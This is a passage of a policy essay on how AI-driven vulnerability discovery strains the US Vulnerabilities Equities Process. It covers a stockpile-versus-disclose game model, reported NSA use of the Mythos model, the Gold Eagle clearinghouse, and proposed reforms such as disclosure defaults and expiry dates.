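Disclosure can look like unilateral disarmament if China collects flaws by law while the United States discloses the ones it finds. Uren (2025), in *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines*, concludes from DeSombre Bernsen's study of the two countries' exploit supplies that the United States needs to strengthen its own supply to stay competitive. That is harder if an agency reports the flaw behind a good exploit to the software's maker.

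The comparison with disarmament fails because a country that scraps a missile leaves its rival's missiles intact, while a patch disables every copy of an exploit. Disclosure is therefore less one-sided when the two countries' stocks of exploits overlap more. Suppose the NSA discloses 100 flaws in products that both countries use. If China already holds 5 of them, the United States gives up 100 exploits to eliminate 5 of China's, and the critics have a strong case. If China holds 50, it loses half as many exploits as the United States, without having agreed to give up any.

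So far there is little direct evidence that patches are taking exploits away from attackers. Mosk found that after firms got access to Mythos, the chance that attackers were already using one of their flaws when it was published fell by about 70 percent relative to Chinese firms. But attackers exploited as many flaws as before, and Mosk interprets the drop as a sign that Mythos found flaws before attackers did. Mythos therefore probably found few flaws that attackers were already using. His data would not include exploits that a foreign government was saving for later.

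A patch also works only once it is installed, and American owners may install patches faster than Chinese ones. InternetUA's *ШІ змінює правила кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian article about an essay by the writer Chang Che, gives figures for the PHP flaw that caused the alarm in autumn 2026. A week after the flaw became public, the United States had patched more than a quarter of its vulnerable services and China had patched 4 percent. Che concludes that China has become good at collecting flaws but remains bad at fixing them. If this gap is typical, the NSA could keep using many flaws against Chinese networks for a while after disclosing them. But the figures cover only one flaw over one week, and a likely spying target, such as a foreign ministry, probably patches faster than the average website.

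### A game between two states

In *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?*, Moore, Friedman and Procaccia (2010) modeled this choice as a mathematical game between two hostile states that use the same software, which contains one flaw.

1. Chance decides which state finds the flaw first. If the two are equally skilled, each has a probability of one half.
2. The finder either defends, by reporting the flaw to the maker, or stockpiles it. If it reports the flaw, the maker fixes it immediately and the game ends.
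3. If the finder stockpiles the flaw, the other state finds it too with probability r, which measures the overlap between their searches.
4. A state that finds the flaw second has the same choice. It doesn't know that it is second, so each state needs a single policy for every flaw it finds.

In the model, a government scores 1 if it has a flaw that its rival lacks, and −1 if the rival has one that it lacks. An unfixed flaw also harms the public in both countries, because criminals and others can use it. This harm, δ (delta), has a value between 0 and 1. It can represent how much a country depends on the software, since a country that runs more hospitals and power plants on it has more to lose.

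| How the game ends | State that found it first | Other state |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody reports the flaw | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first finder has it | 1 − δ | −1 − δ |
| Both have it and neither reports it | −δ | −δ |

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither state can do better by changing only its own. If two equally skilled states with δ = 0.4 both stockpile everything, each is as likely to have the advantage as the other. The gains and losses from this cancel out on average, and each state is left with −0.4.

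Now suppose state B switches to reporting while A continues to stockpile. Half the time B finds the flaw first, reports it and gets 0. The other half, A finds it first and keeps it. B then has a chance r of finding the flaw as well and getting it fixed, which destroys A's copy. If B doesn't find it, B gets −1.4. On average, B gets

−0.5 × (1 − r) × 1.4

This is −0.63 when the overlap is low (0.1), which is worse than the −0.4 from stockpiling, and −0.28 when the overlap is high (0.6), which is better. The table gives the average results for A and then B.

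| Policies | Low overlap (r = 0.1) | High overlap (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Both stockpile | −0.40, −0.40 | −0.40, −0.40 |
| A stockpiles, B reports | 0.27, −0.63 | 0.12, −0.28 |
| Both report | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When overlap is low, each state does better by stockpiling, regardless of what the other does. Both end up with a payoff of −0.4, although both would have done better if they had both reported everything. When overlap is high, a state does better by reporting if the other stockpiles, so in equilibrium one state reports and the other stockpiles.

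In this example, it is never stable for both states to report the flaws they find, because a state that trusts its rival to report can gain by keeping a flaw that only it has found. Moore and colleagues find that this holds in general unless δ reaches its maximum of 1. Two governments that agreed to disclose everything would therefore both be tempted to cheat, and neither could easily catch the other.

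High overlap weakens the disarmament objection, but the objection still partly holds. One state has to report, and each would prefer that the other do it, since the stockpiler gets 0.12 and the reporter gets −0.28. A government that convinces its rival that it will never disclose can push the rival into disclosing. China's collection rules could have this effect, whether or not anyone intended it.

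### How dependence changes the answer

For two equally skilled states, the payoffs above give a simple condition. Both will stockpile only if

δ ≤ (1 − r) / (1 + r)

| Overlap (r) | Both stockpile if δ is at most |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 |

In 2010 Moore and colleagues used Ozment's counts of duplicate reports to estimate that r was probably close to 0.1 for Windows, and they expected states to stockpile flaws aggressively. At that level, a state would report a flaw only if it were extremely dependent on the software. If AI raises r to 0.6, a δ of just over 0.25 is enough for the state to report it. Because r is the chance of overlap for as long as the flaw matters, it is higher for a flaw that a state plans to keep for five years than for one it will use next week.

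The original model gives both states the same δ, but real countries differ. Suppose A depends heavily on the software, with a δ of 0.8, while B has a δ of 0.2, and the overlap is 0.3. B does better by stockpiling, whatever A does. Given that, A gets −0.8 if it stockpiles too, but −0.63 (−0.5 × 0.7 × 1.8) if it reports. The only equilibrium is for A to report and B to stockpile. Stockpiling would leave A worse off, even though critics could fairly say that A was disarming alone by reporting.

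Whether the United States resembles A depends on the product. American hospitals and companies rely heavily on Windows and on American network equipment. China is trying to rely on them less, and one of the industry ministry's databases covers only Chinese-made technology used by the government. As Chinese agencies replace American products, a flaw in an American product becomes more dangerous to Americans than to China, and less useful to the NSA. But slow patching leaves Chinese networks open to criminals for longer, which raises China's δ for whatever American software it still uses.

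When one state is more skilled and so more likely to find flaws first, the weaker state gives up stockpiling at a lower δ, because it is more often the victim. A government whose AI models fall behind therefore has more reason to disclose the flaws it finds, and a government with a clear lead has more reason to keep them. This part of the model supports NOBUS, but only while the lead lasts.

Moore and colleagues also studied a version in which states attack instead of stockpiling. If both have the flaw, whoever strikes first gains 1 and the other loses 1. Suppose the states are equally skilled, but one would strike first three times out of four. At an overlap of 0.1, the other, more patient state averages −0.05 by keeping its flaws and −0.45 by reporting them, so it should keep them. At an overlap of 0.6, it averages −0.3 by keeping them and −0.2 by reporting them, so it should report them.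 An army that saves exploits for a future war is patient in this way, and it loses more by waiting when overlap is high.

The numbers are reliable only if the payoffs are realistic. The model assumes that makers fix flaws instantly and owners install the patches at once, which makes reporting look better than it is. It also assumes that an advantage disappears when both sides have the flaw. That is reasonable for a threat of attack but less so for spying, since two governments can both learn something by reading a third country's mail through the same router. An agency that mainly wants intelligence therefore has more reason to keep a shared flaw than the model implies.

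The case for disclosure gets stronger as more rival countries are counted. If five hostile governments each have an independent 10 percent chance of finding the router flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 41 percent. The NSA still gives up only one exploit by reporting the flaw, while the patch disables any copies the five governments hold.

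## Applying the US process to flaws found by AI

When officials wrote the VEP charter in 2017, agencies mostly found flaws themselves or bought them. By late 2026, a flaw could also reach the government in new ways. The NSA could find the router's missing length check with an AI company's model. The company could find the flaw itself and tell officials. Or someone could submit it to Gold Eagle, a government clearinghouse for vulnerability reports that opened in July 2026.

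Under the charter, a flaw goes to the Equities Review Board only if it is "newly discovered" and "not publicly known". Agencies can also skip this review for some flaws under exceptions for partner agreements, sensitive operations and rapid disclosure. The government does not seem to have published guidance on how these tests apply to flaws found by AI, so the answers in this table are inferences from the charter's wording.

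| How the flaw arrives | Newly discovered? | Not publicly known? | Exceptions that might apply | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA finds it with a company's model | Yes, once an analyst confirms it | Yes, unless somebody has told the maker | Sensitive operations, perhaps partner agreements | Review |
| An AI company tells officials before the maker | Probably | Yes | Partner agreements, rapid disclosure | Unclear |
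| A maker tells officials about a flaw in its own product | Probably | No | None needed | No review |
| Somebody submits it to Gold Eagle | Unclear | Yes, until the maker hears of it | Rapid disclosure | No review |

### Flaws the NSA finds with a company's model

In June 2026, news outlets reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos for attack as well as defence. Curry (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* that the agency used the model first on its own systems and then to test Microsoft's. The Financial Times reported that by June the agency was exploring offensive operations. Anthropic's engineers were showing NSA officials how to use the model and build custom applications with it, even though the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Semafor reported that the NSA was using Mythos for hacking, but Curry writes that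 it is unclear whether the agency had used the model in live operations.

Suppose an NSA analyst uses Mythos to search the router's software, and Mythos finds the missing length check. Under the U.S. Government charter, a zero-day is newly discovered when the government discovers it. A model used by an analyst is a tool, much like a fuzzing program, so the discovery is the government's. The charter also covers contractors, so the same is probably true if an Anthropic engineer working for the NSA runs the search. If the router's maker doesn't know about the flaw, the NSA should submit it for review.

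Deciding when the NSA has discovered a flaw is harder. Under the charter, a flaw must be exploitable to count as a zero-day, and a large AI search first produces a long list of suspected flaws that someone has to check. In late May, Anthropic's scan of open-source projects had a backlog of 4,450 suspected serious flaws. An agency with the same backlog could argue that it had not yet discovered a zero-day among them, and the charter sets no deadline for checking.

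This could leave dangerous flaws unreported even if nobody intends to hide them. NSA analysts would naturally start with the suspected flaws that look useful for spying. A serious flaw in hospital equipment that no foreign target uses could stay unexamined in the agency's files for years. The gap mattered less when people searched for flaws themselves, because an analyst usually understood a flaw by the time they had found it.

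The exception for partner agreements might apply if the NSA's contract with an AI company made the model's findings confidential. No such term is public, and an AI company has less reason to want one than an exploit broker does, because it sells access to a model and loses nothing when somebody patches a flaw. The company could even require the agency to report what the model finds. The exception for sensitive operations seems more likely to let the NSA bypass the board, for example if the agency found the router flaw while preparing to break into a particular ministry. The conditions for using that exception are classified.

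Mythos has also found flaws in the government's own software. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* that tests of the model found weaknesses in secret systems. The charter explicitly covers software that government staff write for official use, but its definitions fit such software badly, because a flaw counts as publicly known once the maker is aware of it, and here the maker is a government agency. The poor fit probably does little harm, since agencies have strong reasons to fix their own systems.

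### Thirty days of early access

*Executive Order 14409* (2026), the June order on AI and software flaws, could regularly give the NSA new models before other organisations have them. It describes a voluntary arrangement in which AI developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models.

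The order makes this access subject to "use, and nondisclosure requirements", among other protections, but does not define them. These requirements could bar the NSA from using a borrowed model for attacks, or only protect the developer's trade secrets. The order also does not specify what should happen to flaws that officials find during the 30 days.

A head start this short could end before the board reaches a decision. Suppose the NSA gets a model on day 0, finds the router flaw on day 10 and submits it at once. Trusted partners get the model on day 30, and one of them finds the same flaw on day 60. If the agencies disagree about the flaw and nobody appeals, the charter's time limits put the board's final decision between day 35 and day 65. If the board took until after day 60 to decide whether the NSA could keep the flaw secret, a partner would already have found it.

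### Flaws a company reports to officials

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about their cryptographic discoveries before announcing them. A company could also tell the government about an ordinary software flaw without telling the software's maker, at least for a while. Whether the board would then have to review the flaw depends on whether the government "discovers" a flaw when a company reports it.

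The charter's wording can be read either way on whether the board decides what happens to a flaw that a company reports to the government. Its opening paragraph covers flaws of which the government "obtains knowledge", and its definition of "newly discovered" includes both zero-days and new information about them. A company's report seems to qualify under either phrase. But a separate passage on flaws identified by businesses, researchers and foreign governments requires agencies to safeguard that information and, "as appropriate", encourage the finder to disclose the flaw. This passage makes most sense if the finder, not the board, decides whether to disclose.

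The broader reading is probably right. If the process covered only flaws the government discovered itself, exploits bought from brokers would also escape review, but the process has covered purchased flaws since 2010. An agency that wanted to avoid the board could still cite a passage that supports the narrower reading.

A flaw that a company shares with the government might not need a review by the board, because the charter's exceptions could apply. The company might have shared the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement, or might intend to tell the software's maker soon. The charter doesn't define "rapid" disclosure, and it has no rule that brings a flaw back to the board if the disclosure stalls.

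The clearest gap is for flaws that makers find in their own products. Suppose the router's maker uses its own AI tools to find the missing length check and tells the NSA about it. Under the charter, the flaw would count as publicly known, even if no customer had heard of it and no patch existed. The NSA could then use it against the foreign ministry until a patch came out, without having to ask the board.

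That window used to be fairly short, but a maker whose AI tools produce hundreds of flaws a month may take a long time to patch each one. Officials could close this gap by counting a flaw as publicly known only once a patch or a public description exists. An agency would then need the board's approval to use a flaw that the maker was still fixing. Intelligence agencies would lose little, because the patch will soon end their access.

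Disclose.io, which promotes safe ways of reporting flaws, criticised the June order for leaving such questions open. Its *Policy Pulse* (2026) argues that the order arranges for the government to assess what AI models can do but creates no route for disclosing what the models find. It also warns that the 30-day window makes it normal for AI companies to give advance notice to the government but not to defenders. The window covers access to models, not reports about flaws, but officials with access to a model can find the flaws themselves.

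### How Gold Eagle works

Gold Eagle is the clearinghouse that the June order told the Treasury to set up. The deadline was 2 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that it launched on 14 July. Another law firm's guide, Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), lists Gold Eagle's managers as the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). Participation is voluntary, and K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that nobody has to report anything.

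The order requires the Treasury to consult the NSA's director on the clearinghouse, and the NSA is part of one of the three departments that manage the clearinghouse. But no public document seems to specify whether NSA staff can read individual reports, or whether they see them before the software's maker does.

Reports come in through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a website run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* says that anyone can report a flaw, anonymously if they like. Software then checks the reports, removes duplicates and ranks the rest. Human analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center then take over, and contact the software's maker when a case needs coordinated disclosure. ExecutiveGov describes a different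 order, in which Gold Eagle sorts the reports before cases are opened in VINCE for those that qualify.

Gold Eagle also searches for flaws. A senior White House official quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* said it would use models such as Mythos to find them, and that government and industry engineers would decide together which to fix first. The administrators were still building a way to share flaws with the people who need to know without leaking them to others.

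Almost nothing that enters Gold Eagle is likely to reach the Equities Review Board. The clearinghouse is part of the government's coordinated disclosure work. Third Way's *To Patch or Not to Patch* explains that this work runs separately from the VEP. If a researcher submits the router flaw, the exception for rapid disclosure fits well. If Gold Eagle's own engineers find it, the government has discovered the flaw itself, but the engineers also intend to disclose it.

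Skipping the board is a good result if the maker hears about the flaw quickly. Katie Moussouris, who now runs the consultancy Luta Security, doubts that it always will. She told Cybersecurity Dive for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that the CERT Coordination Center does not have money for enough analysts. According to the article, reports could wait for weeks or months. During that time, the government would have a flaw the maker didn't know about, and the exception would still apply because it depends on what officials intend.

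The store of waiting reports is also worth stealing. Moussouris asked why anyone would hack a thousand software projects when they could "hit the bug jackpot" in one place.

Moussouris does see value in a clearinghouse that checks reports and removes duplicates before they reach the software's maintainers. She thinks a realistic aim is to stop government agencies from duplicating each other's searches. That aim could create a conflict of interest if the NSA is keeping a flaw secret in a product that Gold Eagle plans to search. The agency could quietly suggest that the searchers look elsewhere. There is no sign that it has done this, but no published rule seems to forbid it.

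### Whether spies may use a submitted flaw

A company that reports a flaw to Gold Eagle will want to know whether the government might use it for hacking, and the order does not ban this. The launch statement by the White House (2026) describes Gold Eagle's purpose as finding and patching flaws and quotes War Secretary Pete Hegseth's promise to "relentlessly patch vulnerabilities", but it does not mention offensive use.

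The closest thing to a ban is in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about threats. Gold Eagle depends on this law, according to the White House official who briefed The Record. Under the text in the U.S. Code, agencies may use what companies share "solely for" listed purposes, which are protecting computer systems, identifying threats and vulnerabilities, and responding to specific threats of death or serious injury and a few other dangers and crimes. The law calls the information it covers a "cyber threat indicator", which can include a security vulnerability under the definitions in the U.S. Code (2020).

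Ordinary spying is not on the list, so if a company submits the router flaw under this law, the NSA should not be allowed to use the submission to read a foreign ministry's mail. This is an inference from the law's wording, and lawyers could find ways around the restriction. For example, breaking into a hacking group's router might count as identifying the source of a threat, and breaking into a terrorist's might count as responding to a threat of death.

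It is also unclear which submissions the law covers. Wiley Rein advises companies to check whether taking part in Gold Eagle qualifies for the law's protections, and suggests contracts as a fallback. It is even less clear whether the law covers an anonymous report made through a university's website.

A stopgap measure keeps the law in force only until 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the law through 2035. If it lapses, one of its clauses should keep its limits in place for information that companies had already shared, but new submissions would not be protected.

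Even a permanent law would restrict only the use of the submission, so the NSA could still find the same flaw independently and use it. Before AI, an agency that claimed to have independently found a flaw already reported to it would have looked suspicious. Now an analyst who has never seen the report can ask a model to search the router and perhaps find the flaw overnight. A limit on the use of submissions therefore protects people less as AI models find the same flaws more easily. To make the limit effective, Congress would have to extend it to any submitted flaw, however the agency learned of it.

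### How many flaws the board can review

Even flaws that clearly qualify for review might overwhelm the board. If agencies are keeping 1,000 flaws, the yearly reassessments alone would average about 83 per monthly meeting. The table assumes that a meeting lasts four hours and that the board discusses every flaw.

| Retained flaws | New flaws each month | Flaws per meeting | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
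| 50 | 5 | 9 | 26 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0 | 83 | 3 minutes |
| 1,000 | 100 | 183 | 79 seconds |
| 5,000 | 500 | 917 | 16 seconds |

The first row is consistent with Healey's 2016 estimate that the government kept dozens of flaws. Nobody outside the government knows how many it keeps now. The agencies would hold 1,000 flaws at a time if they kept 200 new ones a year for five years each, or 100 new ones a month for ten months each. An agency with a model like Mythos could easily do either, although it might not have a use for that many.

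In practice, the board has to discuss only the flaws on which agencies disagree. If they disagreed about 5 percent of 83 flaws, the board would have about four disputes per meeting and an hour for each. But this moves the work to the agencies, which have only five business days to respond to each new flaw. If the NSA submits 100 flaws in a month and Homeland Security has time to examine 20, the NSA's recommendation alone may decide the other 80.

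Hiring more experts would help and would not cost much. If five agencies each spent four hours on every flaw, reviewing 1,000 flaws a year would take 20,000 hours, the work of about eleven full-time specialists. Board members' attention is scarcer, because they have to weigh the value of reading a foreign ministry's email against the risk to a hospital, and they can't delegate that judgment to technical staff.

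More staff would not fix the yearly schedule either. If AI cuts the average exclusive period to ten months and the risk of rediscovery is constant, the chance that someone else finds a flaw within a year is about 70 percent (1 − exp(−12/10)). Most retained flaws would therefore be rediscovered before their first reassessment. Quarterly reviews would reduce the chance of rediscovery before the first reassessment to 26 percent (1 − exp(−3/10)), but with 1,000 retained flaws, they would also raise the number of reassessments per meeting from 83 to 333.

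### Proposals to rebuild the process

In the title of their September 2026 article calling for changes, Healey and Daniel write of "moving beyond" the existing process. That goes further than Healey did after the Shadow Brokers' first release, when he wrote that the evidence showed only that the process needed strengthening, not that it was hopelessly broken.

Healey and Daniel also recall that some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to report them. Agencies might therefore accept automatic disclosure of the worst flaws more readily than outsiders expect, as long as they can keep enough other flaws to use.

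Most earlier proposals dealt with who controls the process. Schwartz and Knake wanted President Obama to set it out in an executive order and to stop agencies from signing non-disclosure agreements when they buy exploits, according to The Intercept's *Ex-White House Officials Criticize Vague Rules Around Disclosure of Hacking Tools* (2016). They also wanted Homeland Security to replace the NSA in running the secretariat. In May 2017, days after WannaCry, members of Congress from both parties introduced the PATCH Act, which would have established the board in law, made Homeland Security its chair, and required regular reports to Congress. The bill never became law, and the administration published the charter that November.

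In *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, Willcockson later argued for a law. He wanted experts in vulnerability reporting to design it, with coordinated disclosure as the default and clear statutes to enforce it. He also wanted it to take into account the growing ability of American organisations to find flaws. In 2026, Congress has been debating whether to renew the information-sharing law, but no bill to rewrite the VEP seems to have appeared.

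A law would stop a president from quietly reversing the preference for disclosure. It would barely constrain intelligence agencies unless it also changed the test for keeping a flaw. But Congress could write definitions into the law that AI soon makes obsolete, as has already happened to the charter's definition of "publicly known". Congress could avoid this by putting the preference for disclosure, the board's membership and the reporting duties into law and letting officials update the definitions.

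A ban on non-disclosure agreements would close the gap for partner agreements, but its drawbacks would depend on the seller. An exploit broker that wants to sell the same flaw again would probably refuse to deal with the government, so police and intelligence agencies would lose access to tools like the one the FBI bought in the San Bernardino case. An AI company would lose much less than a broker, because its product is the model. A ban that covered only flaws found with AI companies' models would therefore close the new part of the gap with few drawbacks and leave the exploit trade as it is.

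### Disclosure by default and expiry dates

The charter already states a preference for disclosure, but every flaw still goes through the same steps. Under a stronger default, an agency would report each confirmed flaw to the maker within, say, ten business days unless it asked the board for permission to keep the flaw secret. The board would review only those requests. If agencies found 500 flaws in a month and asked to keep 20, the board would have 20 new cases instead of 500.

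This default would fix much of the capacity problem, and the agencies would lose mainly flaws they didn't want enough to ask for. It would fail if they asked to keep everything, so the board would have to reject weak requests quickly. It also wouldn't cover the thousands of suspected flaws that nobody has checked. For those, the default could require an agency to check each one or hand it to the software's maker within a fixed time, but the makers would then have to sort real flaws from false alarms.

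Expiry dates would limit how long an agency could keep a flaw secret. For instance, it would have to disclose the flaw after six months unless the board voted to extend the permission. Under the yearly reassessment, a flaw stays secret until somebody decides to release it. If agencies keep 20 new flaws a month for five years each, they will eventually hold 1,200. With a six-month limit and no extensions, they would hold 120, so the board would have fewer flaws to review and fewer could be stolen.

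Expiry dates would hurt the agencies more than any other change discussed here. A military planner who needs a working exploit on the first day of a war cannot rely on one that may have expired by then. Each disclosure would also let past targets search their records for signs of the exploit. In 2016, civil liberties groups asked for agencies to disclose every flaw after a short time, publish regular reports and review each flaw separately. Aitel and Tait called this "a mindbogglingly terrible idea" in a reply quoted by Hackett.

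AI weakens the objection to a six-month limit but does not remove it. If an exploit is likely to stay exclusive for only ten months, the limit takes away about four months of exclusive use on average, not several years. The government would lose the most exclusive use of flaws that really are hard to find, so extensions should be easiest to get for those, and the board would need some way to identify them.

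### Rules by class and automated triage

The board could save time by deciding about whole classes of flaws in advance. It might order agencies to disclose every flaw that lets an outsider control a product used by American hospitals or power plants. It might also let them keep flaws in products that neither the United States nor its allies use, such as a Russian air defence system. The board would then need to discuss only the flaws that no rule covers.

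Class rules should depend on how much harm a flaw could do rather than how soon somebody will find it. Ablon and Bogart could not find a type of mistake or product that predicted how long a flaw would stay secret. A flaw's prevalence and severity are easier to judge. The router flaw would fall under the first rule, so the agencies would have to disclose it without a vote.

That would be a heavy loss, because routers and other edge devices are among the most useful targets for spies. A published rule would also help foreign governments. If the United States always disclosed flaws in a certain American router, a cautious government would buy that router. Keeping the rule secret would avoid this, but the public could not check whether agencies followed it.

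Automated triage would let an AI model do the first assessment of each flaw. The model could estimate how many American organisations use the product, how severe the damage might be and how quickly owners usually install patches. The board would look closely at the highest-ranked flaws and at a random sample of the rest. According to Wiley Rein, CISA already recommends that organisations automate prioritisation wherever they can. Gold Eagle does something similar for incoming reports.

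Intelligence agencies would lose little from triage, since it wouldn't force them to disclose any particular flaw. Its weakness is that many of the charter's questions have no measurable answer. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, an essay by Moussouris, points out that a hospital, a bank and a federal agency can each be right to patch in a different order. A model has even less basis for comparing the hospital's safety with the value of an intelligence source. An error rate of 1 percent among 1,000 flaws could mean ten wrong answers, and if a few flaws cause most of the damage, any of those ten might be as damaging as EternalBlue. The random sample would help officials estimate the error rate but would probably miss the individual mistakes.

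### Testing whether other models can find the flaw

NOBUS depends on a prediction that no rival will find the flaw, and AI makes it possible to test part of that prediction. An agency could run publicly available models on the product to see whether they find the flaw it is keeping. If they do, a rival could find it the same way. Valsorda, who used to lead security for Google's Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that attackers no longer need to read about a flaw because they "can ask their own LLM" (large language model).

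The test would have to imitate a rival's search. Testers would give the model the router's entire software, without naming the login page, and start many separate runs. If any run found the missing length check, the agency would have to assume that rivals could find it too. It would repeat the test whenever a better model came out, because that model might find a flaw that earlier ones had missed.

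A positive result is strong evidence, but a negative one can mislead. If a model has a chance p of finding the flaw in each run, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is

(1 − p)^n

Setting this equal to 5 percent gives about 3/n as the highest value of p that is reasonably consistent with n failures. After 1,000 failed runs, p could still be as high as 0.3 percent. At that rate, a rival that ran the same model 1,000 times would have a 95 percent chance of finding the flaw. The costs in the table are based on Anthropic's figure of about $20 per run for its search of OpenBSD.

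| Failed runs by the agency | Cost | Highest plausible chance per run | Rival's chance in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2,000 | 3% | Up to nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | 0.3% | Up to 95% |
| 10,000 | $200,000 | 0.03% | Up to 26% |
| 100,000 | $2 million | 0.003% | Up to 3% |

To get much reassurance, the agency has to search far harder than it expects any rival to. It can afford to do so for its most important flaws. One search of a product tests every flaw the agency is keeping in it. If its 1,000 flaws were in 100 products, 10,000 runs on each product would cost about $20 million, less than the $25.1 million that the leaked 2013 budget set aside for buying vulnerabilities.

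The agency should use models from several developers, because Semgrep found that different models can miss different flaws. It should also test with the strongest model it can get, even if rivals don't have it yet. Semafor reported in June that the best open-source models were less than a year behind the leading ones. If a leading model finds the router flaw today, the agency should expect that anyone with a good computer could find it within about a year.

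Testing could also reveal which products the agency is interested in, because an AI company, or anyone who had broken into it, could see searches run on the company's servers. Open-weight models avoid this because the agency can run them on its own machines. For the strongest commercial models, the agency would need a private copy or an arrangement that hides its searches.

Of these changes, retesting most directly improves the judgement that NOBUS requires, and most of the flaws it would force an agency to disclose are ones the agency was likely to lose anyway. The board could extend an expiry date only if a recent search has failed to find the flaw, which would limit extensions to the flaws that are hardest to find. Retesting can't cover models that a rival government has built in secret, and it can't detect whether someone has stolen the exploit.
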